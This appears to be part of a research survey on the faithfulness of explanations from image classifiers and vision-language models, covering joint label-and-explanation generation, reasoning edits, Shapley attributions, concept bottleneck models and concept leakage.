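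All three works concern language models. For image classifiers, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* describes widely accepted tests of faithfulness as underdeveloped, but the same approach should work for them too. Researchers could train one husky classifier on dogs in snow and another on dogs against varied backgrounds, then confirm that the first relies on the snow and the second on the ears. A good masking test would give "snow on the ground" a higher score than "pointed ears" for the first classifier and a lower score for the second.

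## Do models that write the label and the reason together give their real reasons?

In the captioning systems of 2016 and 2018, one part chose the label and another wrote the sentence about it. An obvious remedy is to have a single network write both, as NLX-GPT (Sammani et al., 2022) does. Today's vision-language models also write the label and the reason as one text.

### One network for both

In NLX-GPT, CLIP's image encoder, which doesn't change during training, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. A small language model, a compressed version of GPT-2, then uses these vectors to write the answer and the explanation as one text, such as "skydiving because he is in the air with a parachute on". Sammani and colleagues first trained the language model to caption photographs, then to continue a question with the right answer and an annotator's explanation. The label is therefore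 the first word or two of the text, rather than the class with the highest logit in a fixed set.

This design is small and fast. NLX-GPT took about 55 milliseconds per example, compared with about 929 for e-UG, the best earlier system. NLX-GPT was also more accurate than e-UG on VQA-X (83.1% against 80.5%), but less accurate on e-SNLI-VE (73.9% against 79.5%).

Sammani and colleagues also argued for a single model on grounds of faithfulness. In the older systems, they wrote, the model that explains is completely independent of the model that answers, so the explanation is disconnected from the reasoning behind the answer. They described a single model's explanation as "intrinsic, internally affiliated and connected to the reasoning process".

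A year later, Sammani and Deligiannis extended the design to seven tasks at once, including image classification, for which they used their ImageNetX texts. They trained their model, Uni-NLX, on about a million examples in the form "the answer is X because Y". For tasks that don't come with a question, they added a standard one, such as "What category is this?"

### Why shared weights are not enough

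Both models train with one next-word loss over the whole text. For an image and question $x$, an answer $a$ and an explanation $e$, this loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(a, e\mid x) = -\log p(a\mid x) - \log p(e\mid x, a).$$

The first part of the loss trains a classifier that outputs words. The second trains a generator to reproduce an annotator's explanation from the image and the correct answer, as the relevance loss did for the 2016 generator. Neither part is lower when the explanation names the evidence behind the model's answer.

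The explanation's part of the loss is usually also much larger. Suppose the model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.9 and each of the annotator's twelve words a probability of 0.5. The answer then adds 0.1 to the loss and the explanation adds 8.3, so most of what the model still has to learn is the annotator's wording. Sammani and colleagues suspected that weighting all words equally caused some of NLX-GPT's failures, in which the answer was right and the explanation wrong. They tried several fixes, including giving the answer words more weight, but none helped.

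Some of these failures show that an answer and its explanation can disagree even when the same network writes both. To the question "Is it raining?", NLX-GPT answered "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". To "Is it daytime?", it answered yes, because a man was standing in front of a kitchen stove.

Another problem is that a reason written after the label can't have caused it. NLX-GPT can even explain a label it didn't choose if a user types in another model's answer and has NLX-GPT continue from there. Its next words depend only on the image and the text so far, so it writes the same explanation whether "husky" came from its own prediction, a classifier that relies on ears, or one that relies on snow.

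Sharing a network helps in one way, because the language model can write the explanation using the internal vectors it computed when choosing the answer. The 2016 generator had no access to the classifier's final step. If the model chose its answer because of snow, its vectors may still contain traces of that. But the loss still rewards the annotators' reasons, so training discourages the model from reporting those traces.

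On two of its question-answering datasets, Uni-NLX often just joined the question and the answer together, which was an even easier way to lower the loss. If the question was "what is on the table?" and the answer was "cake", the explanation was "there is cake on the table". Sammani and Deligiannis saw the same collapse in models trained on each of these datasets separately, so combining seven tasks wasn't the cause. An explanation like this always agrees with the answer but gives no reason for it, so they were right, in their footnote, not to present such texts as accounts of the model's decision.

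### Explaining afterwards or reasoning first

A current vision-language model can follow instructions to label a photograph $x$ and explain the label in either order. If it labels first, as NLX-GPT does, it chooses a label $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x)$ and then an explanation $e$ with probability $p(e\mid x,c)$. If it reasons first, it writes a text $r$ with probability $p(r\mid x)$ and then a label $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x,r)$.

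An explanation written after the label can still be accurate, just as a person can correctly report why they just braked. But the label is then part of the model's input and strongly affects the explanation. *Recognition-Conditioned Reasoning* (2026) measured this with a model that writes about small human movements. The model's reasoning named the right specific movement 7% of the time without a label in the prompt, 35% with another model's prediction, and 66% with the correct label. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is recognition, not the writing model's perception or reasoning. But the measure only checks whether the text mentions the right label, so a model that copied the label from the prompt would also do well.

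When a model writes its reasoning first, the text can influence the label, but the label is still conditioned on the image $x$ in $p(c\mid x,r)$, so the model can also take it directly from the image. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often reach the final answer early and then write reasoning that depends only weakly on the image. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small model built for reasoning, could answer 36.7% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without its reasoning stage. The model didn't need its reasoning for those questions, though the reasoning may still have affected its answers when it did write it.

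*What, Whether and How?* (2026) puts two such cases in separate categories of error. In one, an early step determines the answer and the remaining steps are unnecessary. In the other, the model gives a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning before it. The second is the "raining" failure in reverse order, and anyone who grades only the answers will miss it.

### Does reasoning first improve the label?

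Accuracy bears indirectly on faithfulness. If a model chooses different labels when it reasons first, the written text must be affecting at least some of them. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) compared answering directly with reasoning first on photographs of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. The models had to name the exact type or species without a list to choose from. The table gives each model's average accuracy when it answered directly, and the change in percentage points when it reasoned first.

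| Model | Average accuracy, direct answer | Change in average | Change on aircraft | Change on flowers | Change on cars | Change on pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.5% | −4.6 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −25.8 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2% | −3.4 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −7.4 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7% | −5.9 | −12.3 | −14.8 | −6.1 | +9.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −7.2 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
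| InternVL3-8B | 29.3% | −3.4 | +0.3 | −13.1 | −5.7 | +5.2 |

With reasoning, the average fell by 2 to 6 points for every model. Zhu and colleagues' own figures show that reasoning helped every model on the pets dataset, by up to 10 points, though they describe a decline across all the datasets. The five models are all small and open, and well behind the best now available.

Their explanation is that long reasoning distracts the model from the image. They tested this by training Qwen2-VL-2B with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and reasoning of a set length. Accuracy fell as they raised the required length from 0–20 characters to 60–80. But even 80 characters is only a short sentence, so the experiment shows little about long reasoning. Their most accurate version, which was rewarded for keeping its reasoning to 10 characters or fewer (about the length of "a red eye"), averaged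 86.5%, while a version that only gave answers reached 85.2%. If these results are typical, training a classifier for accuracy alone will tend to remove the text a reader would want as an explanation.

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples. Its accuracy averaged 80.2% after training on answers alone and 72.0% after training on answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They take this as evidence that better reasoning text doesn't solve the problem. But most of the gap comes from cars, where accuracy was 80.0% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. On flowers and pets, the two versions differed by at most half a point.

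*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) found the opposite. Its model describes the photograph, lists candidate species, compares them and then chooses one. On six datasets of subjects such as birds, dogs and cars, the larger version averaged 88.7% when choosing from a list of options, compared with 80.2% for the base model. Training was essential to this gain, since adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt of a smaller untrained model raised its accuracy only from 74.68% to 74.79%.

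He and colleagues trained in two steps. First they had a larger model write 404 examples of staged reasoning. That model started from visual details that had been selected with the help of the correct label, and they kept sampling until its reasoning arrived at that label. They then used reinforcement learning, part of which compares the photograph $x$ with one of the most similar-looking other species, $x_{\text{neg}}$. For a question $q$ and an output text $o$, it raises the ratio

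$$g = \frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q, x)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q, x_{\text{neg}})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives the text. If a text has probability 0.02 for the right photograph and 0.001 for the lookalike, the ratio is 20. A text that would suit either bird has a ratio near 1.

This reward helps explanation by discouraging stock sentences, but it doesn't separate real features from spurious cues. If the husky stands on snow and the lookalike on grass, anything that depends on the snow also raises the ratio.

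The gain in accuracy can't all be attributed to reasoning, because the training changed several other things. The fairest comparison is with a small model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning. It scored 80.9% on species it had trained on, while the small version of Fine-R1 scored 89.0%. But the model trained without reasoning also lacked the examples from the larger model and the comparison with lookalikes. He and colleagues also found that Fine-R1's visual features were hardly better for telling birds apart than those of the original model (85.0% against 84.3%). They conclude that the training improved how the model uses what it had already learned. This is consistent with the reasoning helping to determine the label, but they didn't test whether the features named in the comparison stage decided it.

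On other tasks, the effect of reasoning depends on how many steps the task has. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with reasoning on 12 kinds of image task. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on counting objects and by 4.6 on locating them, but raised it by 6.1 on mathematics. On the visual puzzles in *VisRes Bench* (2025), reasoning helped every model tested, and open models scored close to chance without it. Recognising a familiar object is closer to counting than to solving a puzzle, which may be why He and colleagues had to teach their model a step-by-step procedure.

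### What happens if someone edits the reasoning?

Changing the text before the model gives its answer tests more directly whether the text matters. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, adapted several such tests from research on language models. One cuts the reasoning short, another inserts a mistake, and a third replaces part of the reasoning with filler. If the answer then changes, it depended on the text. A fourth test rewords the reasoning without altering its meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

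When models could answer freely, the results were hard to use because the tests often rated either 0% or 100% of the examples as consistent. One reason for these extreme scores is that it isn't always clear whether an answer has changed. In a related test, which edits the question instead, a model first placed a horse "on the sidewalk" and then at a "city intersection", and even a person can't tell whether it meant the same place. The tests gave more sensible results on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification.

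The clearest effect comes from robotics. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a system that takes a camera image and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then moves a robot. Swapping the objects named in the reasoning harmed the robot's performance more than any of the six other changes the researchers tried. When they instead corrupted the instruction but inserted the reasoning the system would have written for the correct one, the robot's actions shifted back towards the right object.

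A classifier may depend less on its text than the robot system does, because a photograph of a husky already contains what the model needs to choose the label. The robot system needs words to determine which object to pick up, since a camera image of a table doesn't show that.

Even a label that depends on the text can have a hidden cause. Suppose a vision-language model has learned to associate snow with huskies. Given a photograph of a dog on snow, it writes "pointed ears, thick grey coat, typical of a husky", then outputs "husky". If a researcher changes the text to "floppy ears, short brown coat", the model outputs "beagle". This test shows that the label depends on the words. But the snow caused the model to write those words, and on grass it would have described the same ears as a German shepherd's. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a hidden variable may influence both the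 reasoning and the answer. Detecting such a variable requires changing the photograph too, and checking whether the reasoning changes because of something not stated in it.

### How much of the answer comes from the image?

Parcalabescu and Frank also measured how much the image and the text in the prompt each contribute to an output. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of one piece of input, such as a word or a patch of the image, is the average change in the output's probability when that piece joins the others, over the different combinations of pieces that could already be present. If $\Phi_T$ is the sum of the absolute values for all the words and $\Phi_I$ is the sum for all the image patches, the share of the text is

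$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}.$$

For example, if two words contribute 0.6 and $-0.2$ and two image patches contribute 0.1 each, the absolute contributions total 0.8 for the text and 0.2 for the image, so the text's share is 80%.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters, released between October 2023 and August 2024. On questions about photographs, the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the answer. When the models explained their answers, the text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, and it fell more when the models reasoned first than when they explained afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would rely little on the image to answer and then rely on it more to explain the answer.

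Part of this can be explained without assuming that the stated reasons are unfaithful. A model can't answer without the question, so the question's words will always have large values. In classification, the prompt is the same for every photograph, so however large its share, it can't be why a model labels one image a husky and another a beagle. An explanation also has more words about visible things than the answer "yes", so even a perfectly faithful one would draw on the image more.

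Their other measure, CC-SHAP, compares the contributions piece by piece. It is 1 if every word and patch contributes in the same way to the answer and to the explanation, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and $-1$ if they are opposite. In tests that asked models to match sentences to images, the three older models scored below zero and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored above zero. On open questions, two of the older models also scored above zero.

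A negative score is a warning sign, because the explanation draws on different input from the answer. A positive score is weaker evidence that the explanation gives the model's real reasons, because the two can draw on the same patch for different reasons, as when the patch shows both the husky's coat and the snow around it.

In long reasoning, a sentence about rechecking the image is poor evidence that the model found anything there. Jin and colleagues divided models' reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the models wrote that they were checking the image, with phrases like "Let me double-check the image". These checks became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on, while checks of the argument itself peaked in the middle. When the researchers hid crucial parts of the images, models wrote more of both kinds of check but still seldom declined to answer.

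### Which cues do explanations leave out?

The planted-cue tests in the previous section showed that explanations often omit a cue that changed the answer. The photographs of birds and celebrities that Balasubramanian and colleagues used allow a closer comparison, because the size of each cue's effect is known. Most of the blond celebrities in the collection are women, so gender can mislead a model about hair colour. The table gives the accuracy of four of their twelve models, first when the cue pointed to the right answer and then when it pointed to the wrong one.

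| Model | Birds: accuracy | Explanations that gave the background as a reason | Hair: accuracy | Explanations that gave gender as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 86% | 81% | 81% → 76% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% → 85% | 87% | 93% → 86% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% → 75% | 88% | 92% → 82% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2V-11B | 97% → 49% | 41% | 94% → 88% | 0% |

The background shifted o4-mini's accuracy by 11 points and gender shifted it by 7, yet its explanations mentioned the background 87% of the time and never mentioned gender. Llama's accuracy on birds dropped by 48 points, the most of the four models, but its explanations mentioned the background least often. How often explanations mention a cue is evidently a poor measure of how much the cue matters. Some wrong answers would have occurred without any cue, but this is true of both tasks and can't explain an 87-point difference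 in how often the cue was mentioned.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer gpt-6-luna has the same problem with planted cues.

Sometimes the text shows that something went wrong even though it doesn't name the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many cases of "inconsistent reasoning", in which the model argues for the right answer and then abruptly gives the other one. In one text, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and further away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. This happened more often when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a monitoring system could flag such texts for a human to check. But inconsistent reasoning was less common with visual cues than with written ones, and models also mention visual cues least in their explanations.

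*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that large commercial models perceive images more accurately than smaller ones, but contradict themselves far more often when the visual evidence is too weak to settle the question. Adding "The answer is" to the end of the prompt, or a marker for where the answer should go, also raised models' scores. The prompt's format therefore had some influence on the answer, which an explanation based on visual features, such as a bird's plumage, would leave out.

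### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that language models' explanations help observers predict the models' answers in similar cases. They used 7,000 pairs of cases and randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. The result also held when observers read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

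The failed explanations also differed from those in the hair-colour test. Misleading explanations of income predictions were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. Models mostly seemed to have trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts, with little sign that they concealed sensitive ones. In one exception, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to act when the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk.

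All of these cases were written descriptions with a short list of named features. When a model relies on age, the word "age" is in its input, whereas nothing in a photograph labels the snow. The image studies above also test only whether an explanation names one particular cue, not how well the whole explanation helps someone predict the labels of related photographs.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same model. An explanation such as "her hair is light blond" would let an observer predict a model's label for nearly all similar photographs, and would score well on Mayne and colleagues' test. It would fail on the few photographs where gender changes the label, which are the ones someone checking the model for bias needs to find.

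## Can the label be computed from the words themselves?

A vision-language model that writes its reasoning first can still predict the label directly from the image. To prevent this, some researchers build classifiers that score the image against a set of phrases and calculate the label only from those scores. The phrases that contributed most become the explanation.

### Classification by description

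Menon and Vondrick, in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, built such a classifier without training anything. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features help to distinguish each category in a photo. CLIP then scores the photograph against every phrase on each category's list. If $D(c)$ is the list for category $c$ and $\phi(d,x)$ is the score of phrase $d$ for image $x$, the category's score is the average

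$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x),$$

and the category with the highest average becomes the label. The phrases with the highest scores are the explanation.

Menon and Vondrick published these scores for one photograph and two of the candidate categories:

| Ceviche | Score | Cannoli | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| served with onions, peppers and cilantro | 28.7 | chocolate chips | 27.6 |
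| a dish of seafood | 28.5 | an Italian pastry | 25.4 |
| may have avocado, lime or chili as a garnish | 28.2 | a tube-shaped shell | 25.0 |
| typically includes fish, shrimp or squid | 28.0 | a filling of sweetened ricotta | 25.0 |
| marinated in citrus juice | 27.6 | made of fried dough | 24.7 |
| **Average** | **28.2** | **Average** | **25.5** |

Ceviche scores higher than cannoli, and a template can turn ceviche's top phrase into "this is ceviche because it is served with onions, peppers and cilantro". Since the score is a plain average, anyone can check how much that phrase mattered. Removing it lowers ceviche's average only from 28.2 to 28.1, still well above cannoli's.

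The scores are also hard to interpret as yes-or-no answers. The same photograph scores 27.6 for both "chocolate chips" and "marinated in citrus juice", though few dishes involve both and a marinade isn't visible.

Editing the phrases changes the predictions, which is good evidence that the phrases have some effect. GPT-3's list for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier did poorly on weddings from other cultures. When Menon and Vondrick added clothes such as a dashiki or a kimono, it recognised many more of them. They also added pictures of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP's training. The method found all of them, while CLIP found none from the name alone. But GPT-3 isn't given the photographs, and it described the "Vespa" category, which contains scooters, as a wasp, because "vespa" is Italian for wasp.

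### Concept bottleneck models

The trained version of this idea is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a network predict 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then had a single linear layer predict the species from those attributes. If $a_j$ is the score for attribute $j$, the logit for species $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c+\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j .$$

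A user can change an attribute score and recalculate the label. Koh and colleagues' other task was grading arthritis in knee X-rays. If the model scores a bone spur as present but a radiologist can see that there isn't one, she can correct the score and check whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways: separately, with the label layer learning from the true attributes; in sequence, with the label layer learning from the predicted attributes; and jointly, with one loss for attributes and another for labels. An ordinary classifier identified 82.5% of the birds, compared with 80.1% for joint training, 76.0% for separate training and 75.7% for sequential training. On the knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models did no worse than an ordinary model.

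Because the bird attribute annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including any whose wings were out of view. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the crow and then predicting the attributes crows usually have. Explanations built from those predictions would then be closer to a definition of the species than to a description of the photograph.

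### From weights to a sentence

Each term $w_{cj}a_j$ is that concept's exact contribution to the logit, so a program can sort the contributions and put the largest into a template. Suppose a model scores a photograph 0.9 for "red eye", 0.8 for "long white neck" and 0.2 for "brown wings". With invented weights of 2.0, 1.5 and $-1.0$ for the western grebe, the contributions are 1.8, 1.2 and $-0.2$, and the program writes "western grebe because it has a red eye and a long white neck".

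The same sums can explain why the classifier chose grebe over albatross. If the albatross weights are $-1.0$, 0.5 and 0.5, the grebe's logit is higher by 3.2, and the red eye accounts for 2.7 of that. The contrastive captioning methods of 2017 and 2018 couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to the classifier's weights.

A short sentence can still leave out most of the calculation. If the model has 500 more concepts that each add 0.01 to the grebe's logit, together they add 5.0, more than the red eye and the neck combined. Many designs therefore use a sparse layer, in which most weights are zero.

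### Concepts from a language model

Annotating 112 attributes is practical for 200 bird species, but not for every category in a large dataset. *Label-free* models get their concepts from a language model. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes one that classifies images into 200 activities. GPT-3 generates concepts for each activity, and a filter removes any that are longer than 30 characters or nearly identical to another. CLIP scores every image against the remaining concepts, and a sparse layer learns to predict the activity from the scores. LaBo, the system in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), draws its concepts from 500 GPT-3 sentences per category, at a cost of about 20 cents, and trains only one linear layer.

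These models avoid the expense of labelling concepts by hand, but they depend on the concepts GPT-3 generates and on CLIP's ability to recognise them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) acknowledges that GPT-3 sometimes misses important concepts, and recommends human-labelled concepts for small specialist datasets, such as medical ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that they also still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This is because no list of concepts captures everything in an image that helps predict the label. Given only 22 of the bird attributes, a bottleneck model with separately trained parts identified 47.6% of the birds.

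### Random words in place of descriptions

If classification by description works because of the descriptions, replacing them with nonsense should ruin it. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* with a method called WaffleCLIP. Instead of "a waffle, which has a round shape", CLIP received the word "waffle" followed by random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". They also gave each category the descriptions of another category.

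| Text added to the category name | Average of 8 datasets | Birds | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 51.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 58.6% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 52.4% | 44.3% |
| Another category's descriptions | 55.0% | 52.5% | 33.6% |

Random text did as well as real descriptions, probably because every text still contained the category name. Averaging many variations on "waffle" matches waffles more reliably, as averaging over different wordings did for the original CLIP, and the added text only has to supply variety. The benefit of the descriptions was also small. Menon and Vondrick reported a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet, but the gain was 1.1 points when Roth and colleagues began every text with "A photo of a".

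The last row suggests that the meaning of the words matters for some tasks. Accuracy on satellite images fell by almost 10 points when the descriptions belonged to other categories, although some of the drop may come from category names that appear in the descriptions. For birds, the swap made no difference, so a classifier that explained a grebe with a warbler's features would have been right just as often.

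Roth and colleagues also found that real descriptions changed more individual predictions than random text did, some for the better and some for the worse. Overall, though, real descriptions didn't make the classifier more accurate than random text did.

Concept bottleneck models without category names in their phrases have a similar problem, for a different reason. Suppose CLIP's vector $z$ for an image has 512 numbers, and $T$ is a matrix whose rows are the vectors of the phrases. The concept scores are $Tz$ and the logits are $WTz$, where $W$ holds the learned weights. If the phrase vectors span all 512 dimensions, which takes at least 512 phrases, training can find a $W$ that makes $WT$ equal to any linear classifier on $z$, whatever the phrases mean. Consistent with this, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found on eight datasets that large numbers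 of attributes from a language model performed almost the same as random words. It proposes searching for a much smaller set of attributes that still performs well.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by arranging the decisions in a hierarchy, which limits the concepts available at each step. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its accuracy stopped at 75%, below that of an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts. The lower accuracy is an improvement, but guessing would give 10%, so the meaningless concepts still carried a lot of information about the label.

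### Descriptions without the category name

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied to Roth and colleagues by removing the category name from the descriptions, so that averaging over many variations on the name could no longer raise accuracy. When they assigned descriptions to categories at random, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.08%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. With the descriptions that a language model had written for each category, it was 11.65%. The descriptions clearly carry some information, but far too little to account for the accuracy of a classifier that also uses the names. On birds, accuracy with the descriptions alone was only 3.5%.

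Ma and colleagues then chose better descriptions. For each photograph, their method uses category names to shortlist three candidates. It then picks phrases from a common pool that CLIP scores higher for one candidate than for the others, based on a few labelled photographs of each. "Sailing through the air", for example, separates an albatross from a penguin better than "is a seabird". With these phrases alone, the method's accuracy was 50.2% on ImageNet and 41.5% on birds.

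This shows that descriptions can help separate similar categories, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The category names had already reduced 1,000 candidates to three, and if those three always included the right one, random guessing would be 33% accurate. The selection also favors phrases that CLIP responds to differently, whether or not they are true of the category. When Ma and colleagues added the name back once and drew from a random pool instead of real descriptions, accuracy on flowers was 66.1%, compared with 66.4% for the real ones. But on satellite images, accuracy was much higher with the real descriptions (49.9%) than with the random pool (40.8%).

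### Concept leakage

A concept score can also carry information that its name does not, which researchers call concept leakage. Huskies and German shepherds both have pointed ears, so the true answer to "does it have pointed ears?" is yes for both. But suppose a network gives "pointed ears" a score of 0.95 for huskies and 0.75 for German shepherds. A label layer can then put the boundary at 0.85 and separate the two breeds perfectly. The explanation "husky because it has pointed ears" would correctly identify the score that decided the label, even though having pointed ears doesn't distinguish a husky from a German shepherd.

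Joint training encourages leakage, because the label loss rewards any change in the scores that helps to predict the label. Training the concepts first doesn't prevent it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the label. A model that used graded concept scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should with irrelevant concepts.

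Rounding would also fix the dog example, since 0.95 and 0.75 both become "yes". But yes-or-no answers can still encode the label. Eight of them have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own, whatever the questions are supposed to be about. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that on simple images even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information than expected.

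*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $A_j$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{A}_j$ the model's score and $Y$ the label, the basic quantity is

$$I(\hat{A}_j;Y)-I(A_j;Y).$$

With equal numbers of huskies and German shepherds, the true answer about ears gives 0 bits of information about the breed and the model's score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, to detect whether "pointed ears" also carries information about another concept, such as coat colour.

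A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, each trained once. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and the worst design scored 0.108. An energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and labels go together, scored only 0.002. It predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so there was little to make label information leak into them. Its concepts were therefore less useful as an explanation than those of the leakier models.

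### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is. His example adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 bird attributes. During training, an extra loss penalizes the model for predicting the wrong species when the attributes are set to their true values, which encourages it to keep using them. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the model that had only the attributes, and it predicted the attributes about as well. Correcting its predicted attributes also improved its labels.

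The two models used the attributes similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two training runs of the attribute-only model shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a strong case for using such models, since few people would give up 26 points of accuracy to avoid leakage. He also fairly points out that a partial explanation can be useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of attributes is incomplete. But on at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong, presumably because of the unnamed numbers. A sentence built from the attributes would probably leave out what made the difference on those photographs. An honest template would report how much of the logit came from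 the unnamed numbers.

### Right label, right reason

Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, proposed a stricter score that counts a prediction as right only if both the label and the reason are right. They had GPT-3 list features for each category, then searched Google Images for photographs showing a particular feature, such as a volcano with smoke coming from its crater. In a check of 200 images, people judged 86% of the annotations correct. The model ranks sentences of the form "This is a photo of [category] because there is [reason]". The reason counts as right if it appears in the model's top five.

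On the ImageNet categories, one version of CLIP gave both the right label and a right reason for 0.7% of images, and the right label with a wrong reason for 42.7%. In one case, CLIP recognised a castle but gave a wading bird as the reason. Mao and colleagues then trained a "why prompt", a small set of extra inputs to the image encoder, on pairs of photographs and reasons. The share of images with both label and reason right rose to 3.6%. On a simpler set of ten categories, it rose from 42.6% to 70.8%.

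*Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, which gives each image about three reasons, questions whether such sentences connect the reason to the label at all. For a label $c$, a reason $r$ and an image $x$, the rules of probability require

$$p(c\mid x)\,p(r\mid c,x)=p(r\mid x)\,p(c\mid r,x).$$

Rasekh and colleagues estimated both sides from CLIP's scores for sentences containing "because". The left side was more than four times the right on all four datasets, even at the most favourable setting. CLIP's text encoder evidently doesn't treat "because" as a condition. Their alternative combines the vectors of the image and the chosen reasons directly, then picks the category whose vector best fits the combination. On ImageNet categories, it scored 8.4% on their doubly-right measure without training, against 2.9% for Mao and colleagues' method. But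 it got only 29% of labels right, against 60%.

Neither benchmark tests faithfulness, because the right reasons come from GPT-3's lists and not from the model under test. A husky classifier that relies on snow would be doubly right if it cited pointed ears, but not if it cited the snow. An earlier abstract, also titled *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, set the harder goal of making the model use the right reasons, not just produce them. *VIGOR* (2026) returns to that goal by defining a model's rationale as the image evidence it used. In one of its examples, a model correctly mentions traffic lights while relying on a different part of the picture.

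### Does the score follow its name?

In a strict bottleneck, the concept scores are guaranteed to enter the prediction, and with a linear layer their contributions are known exactly. No captioning model provides this guarantee. But the network that produces the scores is as opaque as any other classifier. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heatmap methods to look for the image evidence behind concept scores and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

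Suppose every husky in the training data has pointed ears and stands on snow, and every other dog has floppy ears and stands on grass. A network can learn to calculate its "pointed ears" score from the snow. The score will match the true concept on every photograph, so concept accuracy will be perfect. Both leakage measures will be zero, because the score carries no more information than the true concept. Rounding the score to yes or no will change nothing. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide such correlations.

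Detecting the problem requires changing the photograph. Painting over the ears should lower the "pointed ears" score, and replacing the snow with grass should leave that score unchanged. If a model passes both checks for each concept it cites, its explanation is much more likely to give the real reasons for its prediction.

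## Can an explanation be built from the neurons behind a prediction?

Wojciechowski and colleagues try to name the neurons of an ordinary classifier, which lacks the layer of named concepts that a concept bottleneck model needs. In their method, a neuron is a convolutional filter, which scans the image for one kind of pattern and produces a map of where it responds. The method ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to the prediction, labels the top ones, notes where in the image they responded, and has a language model turn these notes into prose. It leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no training set of human-written explanations, only one handwritten example in the language model's prompt.

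### Ranking the neurons

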